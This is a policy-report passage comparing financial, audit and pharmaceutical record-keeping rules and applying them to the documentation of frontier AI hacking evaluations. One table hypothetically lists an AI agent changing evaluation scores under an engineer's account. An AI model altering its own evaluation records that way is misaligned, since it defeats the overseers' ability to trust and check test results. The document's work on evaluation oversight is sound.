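Messages survived if they were under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve evidence for a case. But a hold protects only what somebody has already identified as relevant. The firm could not produce messages that investigators had requested in at least 12 cases, eight of them run by SEC staff, according to the order as quoted by NBC Chicago. The firm discovered the loss in October 2019 and reported it to the SEC in January 2020, but it told only one of the eight SEC teams that its subpoena response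 was incomplete. The other teams could have wrongly concluded from the missing messages that nobody had written anything of interest.

The SEC concluded that the effect on those investigations was "unknown – and unknowable". It fined the firm $4 million, or about nine cents per message. This was the firm's third penalty for failing to keep electronic records, after $700,000 in 2005 and the $125 million in 2021.

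In a lawsuit, a court can sometimes assume that missing electronic evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. According to JD Supra, this requires proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, which would be hard to show for a botched clean-up. The SEC did not have to prove intent, because failing to keep the messages was itself a violation.

### Whether the penalties punished paperwork

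Critics argue that the off-channel penalties were out of proportion to any harm. The SEC's present leadership agrees. In an April 2026 statement, it blamed the previous leadership and described the 95 cases as a misallocation of resources that "identified no direct investor harm". The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, complained of "vastly disproportionate penalties" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

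Another objection is that no firm could fully comply. In a September 2024 dissent quoted by Choe and Patrone, SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda doubted that firms had "an achievable path to compliance". The firm in that case, Qatalyst, had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. People now text much the way they once talked in the corridor, and the rule never required firms to write down corridor conversations.

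The SEC officials who began the sweep had addressed the point about harm in 2021. Gurbir Grewal, then head of enforcement, argued that missing records directly undermined the agency's ability to protect investors. Gary Gensler, then chair, recalled that traders had used unofficial channels to commit violations in the 2013 foreign exchange scandal.

The earlier officials have the better argument on the principle. If the SEC had to prove investor harm before punishing a firm for losing a record, it would often need the lost record as proof, and the firms that lost the most records would be the least likely to be punished. The finding of no direct investor harm is also compatible with JPMorgan's admission that it had impeded investigations, since an obstructed investigation may never identify a victim. This reasoning justifies a penalty, but not an average of $24 million. It is also hard to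 explain why JPMorgan paid about thirty times as much for unsaved texts as for deleting 47 million messages, even allowing for the deletion being accidental.

### The change of policy in 2025 and 2026

The SEC brought no similar settlements in the year or so after January 2025. Its new chairman, Paul Atkins, called the agency's earlier approach "not the way a regulator should act", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025). Nicodemus (2026) reported in March that Uyeda had told investment advisers off-channel violations alone would no longer be a priority.

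The record-keeping duty remained in force. The SEC refused to reopen old settlements, and FINRA fined another broker-dealer $750,000 over off-channel messages in early 2026. The SEC also continued a case against Arete Wealth Management, whose representatives allegedly used text messages to hide that they were soliciting investors for an oil and gas offering that turned out to be a fraud. Arete argued that the phrase "business as such" was too vague to enforce. In February 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument and let the record-keeping charge proceed, finding that the texts plainly concerned broker-dealer business. The allegations were still unproven, but they show why investigators want such messages.

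ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that by July the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October. One would clarify or remove the "business as such" test for broker-dealers, and the other concerns investment advisers. Sidley notes that the SEC has labelled both "deregulatory", which suggests that firms would have to keep fewer messages. The "business as such" test does not limit the duty to keep blotters and order tickets, whose contents Rule 17a-3 sets out item by item.

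## Audit working papers after Enron

An auditor's judgement is harder to record than a transaction on a broker's order ticket, because a later reader needs the reasoning as well as the facts. Public companies hire auditors to check their accounts, and investors see little more than the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts are sound. Working papers are the file supporting that opinion, and they contain the audit plan, the procedures the auditors carried out, the evidence they obtained and the conclusions they reached. A developer's statement that a model adds little danger is also a judgement, and it needs a similar file to support it.

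### The destruction of the Enron papers

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. As Enron's troubles became public, Andersen told its employees to destroy documents in line with the firm's retention policy, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). Andersen already expected the SEC to investigate soon and ask for those papers, as SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* explains. Quimbee's case summary, *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, reports that the firm repeated the instruction several times and that staff destroyed a substantial amount of paper and electronic material.

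A retention policy also sets out what employees may throw away, so an order to follow it could look routine, and nobody had to tell the staff to break a rule.

A jury convicted Andersen under a witness-tampering law, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the jury instructions "failed to convey the requisite consciousness of wrongdoing", as quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005). Prosecutors also had to show that the firm had a particular official proceeding in mind, according to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. By then the indictment alone had effectively destroyed the firm, as Perkins Coie observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen*.

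### New crimes and a seven-year rule

By then, Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had created two crimes. The first applies to anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, and carries up to 20 years in prison. It also covers people who act in contemplation of an investigation that has not begun, so a prosecutor with a case like Andersen's would probably not have to tie the shredding to a particular proceeding.

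The second crime applies only to auditors. The Act requires them to keep their working papers for five years, and an auditor who knowingly and wilfully fails to do so faces up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the auditor meant to obstruct anybody.

The SEC lengthened the period to seven years in *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews*, a rule that took effect in March 2003. This matched the period planned by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress had just set up to write audit standards and inspect audit firms.

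The rule also changed which documents auditors had to keep. Existing audit literature had required them to keep only records that supported their report, according to the SEC's explanation, reproduced on the accounting site IAS Plus. A firm could therefore meet the requirement while leaving out every document that undermined its report. The new rule covers memoranda, emails and other records that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data related to the audit. Auditors must keep these records even if they are inconsistent with the final conclusion on a significant matter, according to a summary by the law firm Olshan. For example, if a junior auditor writes an email doubting that a client's largest customer will ever pay, the firm must keep the email even after the partner decides that the customer will pay.

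### The competent stranger

The central test in the PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, is whether the papers would enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, when and how extensively, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and on what dates. The PCAOB drew on a test that the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, already used for government audits.

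The imagined reader has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the client's industry. Auditors therefore don't have to explain basic concepts, which keeps the file to a manageable size. But the reader didn't take part in the audit and cannot fill gaps from memory.

Several other requirements follow from this test:

- Auditors must identify the items they inspected. For a sample of invoices, it is enough to record the source, the starting point and the interval, for example "starting with invoice number 452 and selecting every 40th invoice".
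- They must record information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant matters, and what they did about it.
- They must document disagreements within the team about significant matters and how the team resolved them.
- They must list all significant findings in one completion document, with references to the papers behind each.

If it later appears that the team may have skipped a procedure, the standard also requires the auditor to demonstrate with persuasive evidence that the team performed it. An oral explanation can clarify a written record but isn't enough on its own. An auditor who did the work but didn't record it is therefore in nearly the same position as one who never did it. None of the AI laws covered so far puts this burden on the record-keeper.

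### Closing the file

The auditors must finish all necessary procedures, and supervisors must finish their reviews, before the audit firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file. After that, nobody may delete or discard anything from it. Auditors may still add papers, but each addition must carry the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it.

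A PCAOB amendment cut the time limit for closing audit files from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). For firms with more than 100 listed clients, the new limit applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. Smaller firms got another year, so for clients that use the calendar year, the limit first applies to their 2026 audits.

A firm that releases its report on 1 March must close the file by 15 March. Under the old limit, it would have had until 15 April. If a partner notices in May that a memo on the client's debts is missing, the partner can write one but must label it as written in May. A reader will rightly give it less weight than a memo from February, because the partner already knew the outcome when writing it.

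Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones, and that a shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes. Some opportunity remains, because AS 1215 bans deletion only from the closing date. During the two weeks before that date, the file's reliability depends on the duty to include information that contradicts the auditor's conclusions.

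Auditors must keep the closed file for seven years from the release of the report. If they abandon the audit, they must keep the papers for seven years from the day the work stopped. Under an equivalent rule, an AI developer could not discard the transcripts of an evaluation just because it had abandoned the evaluation.

### Papers altered before an inspection

PCAOB inspectors select audits from a firm's list and read the working papers. Some firms have altered the papers before inspection. In 2021 Jonathan Taylor, a partner at the New York firm Spielman Koenigsberg & Parker, was expecting an inspection and coordinated a months-long effort to alter and backdate working papers, according to Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Hits Audit Partner with Record $150,000 Penalty*. The inspectors noticed that the modification dates in the firm's audit software were inconsistent, and Taylor kept making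 false statements after they pointed this out. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Imposes Record Fine, Raises Stakes for Violations* (2022) reports that Taylor accepted the $150,000 fine and a permanent bar, and that the PCAOB fined the firm the same amount and revoked its registration.

That discovery depended on metadata that the forgers had overlooked. At another firm, Kabani & Company, staff added or falsified hundreds of audit documents, backdated their signatures and reset the clocks on the firm's computers so that the metadata would show false dates too. The SEC reviewed the evidence independently and called the misconduct "troubling on its face". A filing with the SEC describes how an employee left the firm and contacted the PCAOB, which seems to be how the scheme came to light. Staff at a third firm, Raines & Fischer, also changed computer clocks, and printed documents to PDF to conceal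 the alterations, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Punishes New York Audit Firm, Three Partners for Deceiving Inspection Staff*.

An audit trail is only as reliable as the clock that dates its entries, and a firm that controls both can falsify the dates of its own work. The rule on late additions would have let all three firms add the missing papers honestly, but they would have had to show the inspectors when they wrote them.

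These cases are known because the concealment failed. A firm that reset its clocks and gave its employees no reason to report it might never appear in the statistics, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

### What inspectors find in the papers

The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, which means that the firm issued its opinion without sufficient evidence. Across all inspected firms, the share was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) notes that inspectors choose audits largely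 by risk, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

More than twenty years of strict record rules have evidently not made audits reliable, but the rules have let outsiders discover weak audits years before any client collapses, which nobody could do from the published opinions.

The fall to 8% may not be real. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but concedes that this is speculation. Outsiders can't check, because the law makes the draft findings and the firms' objections confidential.

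Enforcement has also slowed. The PCAOB completed 37 actions in 2025, 31 of them before its chair, Erica Williams, left, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. One of the few orders in 2026 was against Zhen Hui, a Hong Kong firm. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues First Enforcement Order Since January* reports that in one of the firm's audits, no working paper showed who had done the work, who had reviewed it or when.

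### Bank guidance for unfamiliar readers

US bank regulators once had a similar test for models, meaning quantitative methods such as credit scoring. Guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, called for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. The OCC (2011) also wanted banks to log every change to a model's code so that someone could audit them.

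The bank test requires enough documentation for a new analyst to understand how the credit model works, while the audit test requires enough for a new auditor to understand what the earlier team did and whether the evidence supports its conclusion. A developer could therefore pass the bank test with a good description of its hacking evaluation and no transcripts.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text has two sentences on documentation, the first of which says that adequate documentation "helps to support effective model risk management". It no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with a model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* adds that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although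 they may still act on unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a request for information on banks' use of AI will follow, so regulators may return to the subject. For now, the guidance has no documentation test for generative and agentic AI, the systems that are hardest for an outsider to understand.

### Retracing 3 of 40

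For the hacking evaluation in the earlier example, the competent stranger would be someone who knows how to test AI agents, understands network security and has never worked on the model. The table applies AS 1215 with that reader in mind.

| Required in an audit file | Equivalent for "3 of 40" |
|---|---|
| Items inspected and how the auditor chose them | Identifiers and versions of the 40 tasks, the larger pool they came from and the selection rule |
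| Procedures performed | Prompts, tools, limits, safeguards and model version, with the scoring code |
| Evidence obtained | All 400 transcripts, each with its score |
| Who did and reviewed the work, and when | The person or AI agent behind each run and each changed score, with the reviewer's name and date |
| Contradicting information and disagreements | Runs with higher scores; an engineer's objection that the time limit was too short |
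| Basis for the conclusion | The reasoning that leads from 3 solved tasks to "little danger", with any threshold and the date the developer set it |

With this file, the stranger could rescore the 400 transcripts and see whether the answer is still 3. The first row would show whether the developer chose its 40 tasks from a pool of 200 after a trial run, in which case it might have left out the ones the model could solve. The last row would show whether the developer set the threshold for "little danger" after seeing the score. If it did, the threshold provides no reassurance.

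The audit rules are too lenient for AI in one respect. An auditor who inspects an invoice usually needs to record only which invoice it was, because the client has the original. But often only the developer has an evaluation transcript, so a list of attempt numbers would be useless to an outside reviewer once the developer had deleted the files. The evaluation file needs to contain the transcripts or point to an archive that must keep them for as long as the file is kept. Illinois's AI auditors have a related problem, since a developer may stop them from taking copies.

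### Whether the rules produce defensive paperwork

Critics object that people who write for an inspector write to protect themselves, filling the file with standard phrases and leaving less time for the work. The rules do add costs. When the SEC (2024) approved the 14-day limit, it acknowledged that the limit might raise the cost of auditing young companies. The number of firms registered with the PCAOB fell by about 21% between 2021 and 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Proposal Would Preserve Quality and Ease Burdens* (2026), an opinion article, argues that many firms no longer find public-company audits worth the costs and regulatory demands. Documentation is only one of those demands, and the article concedes that the causes of the decline are complex.

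The bank guidance is better evidence of how a sensible test can grow into a rigid requirement. In 2025 the OCC issued a bulletin explaining that its guidance did not require small banks to validate their models every year, probably because some banks or examiners had been treating the advice as a checklist.

Volume does not help a file pass the competent-stranger test. A thousand pages of standard phrases would fail if the reader could not find out which invoices the team had checked. In the enforcement cases, the paperwork that was most purely defensive was forged by auditors whose files were inadequate. Honestly adding the missing material late would have been less work than forging it.

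The objection is also weaker for AI evaluations, where software can save the transcripts, settings and scores as the test runs. Nobody writes these records with an inspector in mind, and storing them takes little of an engineer's time. The objection is stronger for written reasoning, and strongest for disagreements. Only the people involved know whether a disagreement took place, and an engineer who expects a lawyer to read a note in five years may prefer to raise the point in conversation.

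## Electronic records in drug manufacturing: FDA Part 11 and EU Annex 11

Drug makers test their own products, as AI developers do. A manufacturer samples each batch of a medicine, measures properties such as strength and purity, and sells the batch only if the results fall within set limits. Many of these tests use up the sample, so nobody can test every tablet, and regulators would need laboratories on the scale of the industry's to test every batch themselves. The FDA tests some medicines already on sale, but for most batches regulators rely mainly on the manufacturer's records.

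Inspectors visit factories at intervals and read the records of batches that patients may have taken long ago. They also rely on each other's inspections. A provision that lets EU authorities rely on FDA inspections in third countries took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). A factory's records may therefore have to satisfy regulators who never visit it.

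Two sets of rules govern the software that holds these results. Part 11 is an FDA regulation on electronic records and signatures. Annex 11 is the EU's guidance on computer systems in drug manufacturing. Both apply alongside the general rules for making medicines, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP).

### Nine qualities of a record

Drug regulators expect records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, or ALCOA for short. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. ALCOA+ appears in the 2025 draft revision of *Annex 11* from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates that worked on the draft with the EU's inspectors.

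The table applies the nine qualities to a drug laboratory and to the 400 transcripts of the earlier hacking evaluation.

| Quality | In a drug laboratory | How an AI evaluation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record names the analyst who ran the test | An AI agent changes a score from an engineer's account |
| Legible | A reader can make out every entry | No current software opens the transcript files |
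| Contemporaneous | The analyst records a weight while reading the balance | An engineer writes down the settings a week after the run |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the first capture or a true copy | Only a summary of each transcript survives |
| Accurate | The value matches what the instrument measured | The scoring code stores an unscored attempt as a failure |
| Complete | The file includes failed and repeated tests | The file omits an abandoned run |
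| Consistent | Dates and sequence agree across records | The log and the transcript give different start times |
| Enduring | The record lasts for the whole retention period | The developer stores transcripts on a temporary server |
| Available | An inspector can get the record on request | Nobody knows which archive holds the run |

"Complete" is the most important addition. A passing result can have the first five qualities (attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate) even if the analyst discarded two failing results before it. Because completeness applies to the whole set of records rather than to each one, a reviewer can check it only by knowing which records should exist.

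### What Part 11 requires

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations dates from 1997, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11*. It sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. Other FDA regulations, known as predicate rules, specify which records a manufacturer must make, and Part 11 applies if the firm keeps any of those records electronically. For example, the US manufacturing rules require laboratory records to include complete data from all the tests needed to show that a batch meets its specification. If the firm keeps those data on a computer, the computer has to meet Part 11.

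Copying Part 11 into an AI law would therefore achieve little without a predicate rule, because the law would protect only the records that another provision required. None of the frontier AI rules in force clearly requires developers to keep full transcripts.

Under eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, a firm must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record it describes. The predicate rule sets how long that record must be kept. Firms must generally keep records tied to a batch until at least one year after the batch's expiry date.

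In a closed system, the people responsible for the records also control who has access. A developer's internal archive of evaluations would be closed in this sense. This gives insiders a great deal of power over the evidence, and most of the controls in the section limit that power.

Part 11's main requirement is an audit trail. The computer must generate it, stamp each entry with the date and time, and "independently record" when operators create, modify or delete a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, so if an analyst corrects 93.8 to 95.4, the 93.8 must remain readable. The FDA may inspect and copy the trail along with the record.

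Access controls restrict the system to authorised people and limit what each of them may do. For example, an employee might be able to enter a result but not sign it. Where the order of steps matters, the software must enforce it, so that a supervisor cannot approve a test before the analyst has finished.

IntuitionLabs explains that an electronic signature must be permanently linked to its record, which prevents someone from moving a signature from a passing result to a failing one. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a username and a password. Firms must also have written policies that hold people responsible for what they sign.

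Validation has to show that the system is accurate and reliable, performs consistently, and can "discern invalid or altered records". A laboratory therefore has to change a result and check whether its software reveals the change.

Part 11 does not require anyone at the firm to read the audit trail, so an inspector may be the first person to look at it, perhaps years after the batch went on sale.

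Bad records can have severe consequences even if the medicine is good. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its manufacturer did not follow good manufacturing practice, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that a missing test result would have been a failure. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no similar rule.

### The narrower policy of 2003

Manufacturers complained that a broad reading of Part 11 would raise costs sharply and discourage them from adopting new technology. The FDA responded in August 2003 with guidance on the rule's scope and application, in which it said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly. Part 11 would generally not apply if a firm used a computer only to produce paper records and then relied on the paper.

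The agency also decided it would normally not enforce Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, retention and copying. It made further allowances, under certain conditions, for systems already in use before the rule took effect in August 1997. It advised firms to decide whether they needed an audit trail by assessing the risk to product quality and to the record.

This retreat was smaller than it looks, because the FDA continued to enforce the rules on access and signatures and the predicate rules did not change. A laboratory without an audit trail still had to keep complete data from its tests, and needed another way to show that nobody had removed any.

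The exception for paper suited typed procedures much better than records from laboratory instruments. A chromatograph, for example, separates a sample into its components and draws a peak for each. The analyst calculates the result from the area under a peak, and can change it by moving the points where the peak starts and ends. A printout shows only the version the analyst chose. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity explains that a printout does not preserve such a record, so the firm has to keep the electronic file.

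The 2018 guidance rests mainly on the predicate rules, so the 2003 policy was no obstacle to it. It recommends that firms review audit trails when they review the record, and that they give administrator rights to people independent of those responsible for the record's content. Unreviewed audit trails and administrators who lack that independence are the two weaknesses that matter most when someone wants to hide a bad result.

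### A failing result and a rerun

In a hypothetical laboratory, tablets must contain between 95% and 105% of the strength on the label. At 10:05 an analyst tests a sample from a new batch and gets 93.8%, a failing result. She tests the batch again at 14:20, gets 95.4% and reports only that figure. At 14:35 she deletes the first result.

Repeating a test until it passes can get a bad batch onto the market, even though the passing result is a genuine measurement. Suppose the batch's true strength is 94% and the method's random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single test would pass about 16% of the time. If the analyst may keep testing until she gets a pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%, within three tests, and to about 58% within five.

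The rerun may be proper. She may have diluted the first sample wrongly, in which case 93.8% would be poor evidence about the tablets. But the laboratory would have to investigate, record the reason and keep the failing result so that somebody else could judge the explanation. The FDA uses the term "testing into compliance" for retesting after a failing result without such a reason.

How much an inspector can learn depends on who controls the audit trail.

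| Event | Trail on, separate administrator | Trail switched off | Analyst is also the administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05: result of 93.8% | Trail records the analyst, the time and the value | A result file exists, without a history | Trail records the result |
| 14:20: result of 95.4% | Trail records a second test of the batch | A second file exists | Trail records a second test |
| 14:35: deletion | Trail records the deletion and keeps the earlier value | The first file disappears | She deletes the file, and may be able to erase the entry or reset the clock |
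| What the inspector finds | A fail, a rerun and a deletion | One pass | Possibly one pass with a clean history |

The last column shows the most dangerous case. An inspector who finds no audit trail has reason to be suspicious, but an edited trail looks like proof that nothing happened. Auditors at Kabani & Company created similarly misleading records by resetting their computers' clocks.

The PIC/S draft would bar all users from editing the audit trail. If the software allows anyone to switch the trail off or change the system's time, only an administrator with no part in making or testing medicines could do so, and either action would have to create its own entry. Every user would also need a personal account, because an entry from a shared account such as "lab1" doesn't show who made it.

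Even so, the audit trail does not show whether the first result was a laboratory error, and it does not include tests the analyst runs on an instrument outside the system. Other records may help reveal such a test, because each test uses up some of the sample and the balance may have recorded the weight of that portion. An AI developer has no such physical trace, although its bills for computing time might reveal a run that is missing from the archive.

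### Reading the audit trail

Unlike Part 11, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the EU text in force, calls for manufacturers to review audit trails regularly. It doesn't specify who should review them, how often or what to look for.

The PIC/S draft is much more specific. The reviewer must not have been directly involved in the work, and the review should normally take place before the batch goes on sale, unless the manufacturer can justify the risk of finding a problem later. In the EU, a specially qualified employee called the Qualified Person certifies each batch for release and must have access to the reviews that bear on that decision.

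Reading every entry would be impractical in a busy laboratory, and the draft acknowledges that it may not be effective. Reviewers should instead look for signs of trouble, such as errors, omissions and "repetition of activities", which would include the analyst's rerun. A colleague who compared the audit trail with her report would find two tests but only one reported result, and could ask her about it while the tablets were still in the warehouse. The draft also calls checking the reason for a change a key element of the review, so "typing error" would not be enough to explain a change from a fail to a pass.

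A review before release can keep a bad batch from patients, while an inspection two years later can only establish what they took. The equivalent point for an AI model is before deployment, especially before a developer releases the model's parameters to the public, because the developer cannot recall them.

A review can also be a formality. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter with a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI. The manufacturer had used AI-generated specifications and master production records (the instructions for making a batch) without adequate review by its quality unit. An audit trail could have dated and attributed each document without showing that nobody had checked it properly.

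### From requirements to retirement

Annex 11 gives validation more attention than Part 11 does. The European Commission's 2011 text applies it to a system's whole life, from "initial requirements until retirement". The PIC/S draft keeps this idea and fills in the steps:

1. The manufacturer writes down what it relies on the system to do. One requirement might be that the system keeps every test result, including failures.
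2. It tests the system against those requirements and keeps the completed test scripts as evidence. Each test must refer to a requirement or specification, or it does not count. The draft wants extra attention on calculations, access rights, audit trails, error handling and restoring data from a backup.
3. It approves the system before using it. If something has failed, it may give conditional approval, but only with a written assessment that the fault will not affect patients, products or data.
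4. It validates the system again after any significant change that could affect those things.
5. It reviews the system periodically, looking for changes that nobody approved and for the combined effect of several small ones.
6. It carries out a final review when it takes the system out of use. If it moves old data to a new system, it has to validate the transfer. The 2011 text specifies a check that the move has not altered the data's value or meaning.

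Validation of this kind would probably have caught the scoring fault that Liu found on the airline benchmark. The obvious requirement is that the code scores every finished conversation. A tester would try conversations that ended in different ways, including unusual ones, and would see that some never received a score. But validation checks only the requirements that someone thought to write down, so a system can pass with a fault that none of them covers.

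System retirement also matters for AI, because a developer that replaces its evaluation software may keep every transcript but lose the ability to read them, or may convert them to a format that drops the tool settings. A validated transfer would compare the old and new files before the developer deleted the originals. The draft suggests using a checksum, a kind of file fingerprint similar to a hash, when moving data into an archive.

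### Suppliers

Manufacturers buy much of their software and rent some of the computers it runs on. Annex 11 requires them to have formal agreements with their suppliers, and with their own IT departments, that set out what each is responsible for. Manufacturers must also give inspectors information about the quality of a supplier's software on request.

Under the PIC/S draft, the manufacturer remains fully responsible for work it gives to a supplier. It may use the supplier's test documents, but must check that they cover the version and configuration it runs. Its staff must be able to produce and explain those documents at their own site, with the supplier's help if necessary. The contract should cover support during inspections, the chance to test new versions before their release, and an exit strategy that leaves the manufacturer in control of its data.

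J.P. Morgan Securities had a supplier's written assurance when it deleted 47 million messages. Under the draft, the firm would have had to ask whether the assurance covered its own configuration and repeat the testing if it did not.

AI developers would find some of this difficult. A developer may run its evaluations on a rented cloud, with an outside company's test questions and an open-source scoring program maintained by volunteers, who will not sign a contract to help with inspections. The developer could still meet the rule's aim by saving a copy of the exact code it used and testing that copy itself.

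### Five pages become nineteen

European regulators had already drafted a detailed Annex 11 in 2008, but it caused such controversy that they published a "slim" version in January 2011, according to *New EU GMP Guide Annex 11 "Computerised Systems"* (2011). The 2011 version is five pages long, including the cover, while the 2025 draft is 19 pages long.

| Subject | 2011 text | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
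| Audit trail | Manufacturer considers one, "based on a risk assessment" | Expected wherever users can create, change or delete data; always on |
| Reason for a change | Manufacturer documents it | Software asks for it at the time of the change |
| Audit-trail review | Regular | By uninvolved staff, normally before release of the batch |
| User accounts | Authorised people only | Personal accounts; no administrator rights for people who make or test medicines |
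| Copies for inspectors | Clear printouts | Complete electronic copy that inspectors can search and sort |
| Archive | Check that data stay accessible, readable and intact | Also protect data and audit trails from changes and deletion |
| Software without vendor support | Not mentioned | Isolate it from networks and the internet |

The most important change, shown in the first row, is that the draft no longer lets manufacturers use a risk assessment to decide whether a system needs an audit trail. The 2011 text allows this, so the company that would benefit from having no trail makes the decision. The draft still leaves many other decisions to risk assessment, including how much to test and how often to review.

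The draft would protect archived data from changes, much like the WORM storage that US brokers use. When someone signs an electronic record on paper, the system under the draft would compute a hash of the record and print it on the page that the person signs. If anyone later changes the record, its hash will no longer match the printed one. The manufacturer holds both the page and the file, so a forger could replace the two together, but would need a new signature.

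### Cost and old equipment

The complaints that led to the FDA's 2003 policy have returned in Europe. *Annex 11 Draft* (2025), a broadly favourable analysis on an industry training site, warns that regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, will raise costs considerably. The draft annex requires these tests only for critical systems that face the internet. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objects that the draft annex tries to cover all the chapters of the manufacturing guide, and it wants separate guidance for computer systems.

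ISPE has a point about the draft's length. The security chapter is the longest, with 20 clauses on matters such as firewalls, antivirus software and USB ports. Most of these clauses apply to any company with a network. They also become outdated quickly, and regulators have taken more than 14 years to revise the current text.

Older equipment is a harder problem because a laboratory instrument can work for decades, long after the vendor of its operating system has stopped issuing security updates. The PIC/S draft calls for manufacturers to update such systems before support ends or, if they can't, to disconnect the machine from computer networks and the internet so they can keep using it. But a disconnected machine can't send its results to a central archive, so someone has to transfer them by hand, and the draft also calls for strict control of USB drives.

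The draft makes no exception for instruments too old to have an audit trail. Manufacturers may use a different practice if they can prove that it gives at least the same control. For instance, a laboratory might have a second person witness each test and sign a numbered notebook, though an inspector could doubt that this was equivalent. In 2003, the FDA instead chose to treat systems from before August 1997 more leniently. A fixed date is easier to apply, but it relaxes the rules most for the systems with the weakest protection.

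The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* justifies the revision by citing the rapid advance of digital technology and the need for clear, practical guidance. This answers the general complaint about change better than the specific one about cost. The regulators are right to insist on audit trails, because they expose the failures that manufacturers have the strongest reason to hide.

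AI developers have few old machines, but their software changes much faster than a laboratory's. If every significant change to the scoring code required a full validation, they might never finish validating. They could instead keep a fixed set of transcripts with known correct scores and run each new version of the code on them, which would take less work. This test would have exposed the faulty check in the tool that Liu used for rescoring.

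### Draft Annex 22 and the test data

The regulators also drafted an annex on AI in drug manufacturing, PIC/S's *Annex 22*. It covers machine-learning models in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It does not cover tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but its rules on test data are closer to what such tests need than anything in Part 11 or Annex 11.

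Suppose a manufacturer trains a model to spot cracked glass vials in photographs. Before training starts, it sets aside 2,000 photographs for testing. The developers must never have had access to these photographs, no copies may exist elsewhere, and an audit trail must log everyone who opens or changes them. If the company is too small to keep developers separate from the staff who handle the test photographs, someone who might have seen the photographs may work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

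Before the test, an expert in the process approves a pass mark no lower than what the old method achieved, such as inspection by eye, and the manufacturer approves a test plan. The manufacturer must then document and justify any departure from the plan, any failure to reach the pass mark, and any test data it left out.

The manufacturer must also record which data it used for testing, "when and how many times". Suppose the model misses the pass mark, the developers adjust it, and it passes on the sixth attempt with the same 2,000 photographs. The developers learned something about those photographs from each attempt, so the sixth score is weaker evidence than a first score would have been. A reviewer can see this from the recorded count. The laboratory rerun raises the same problem, except that here the product changes between tests.

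The manufacturer has to keep all the test documentation together with the test data. The EU's Code of Practice has no equally clear rule for transcripts of tests on general-purpose models.

### The exclusion of generative models

The PIC/S draft applies only to models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". It allows them for less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

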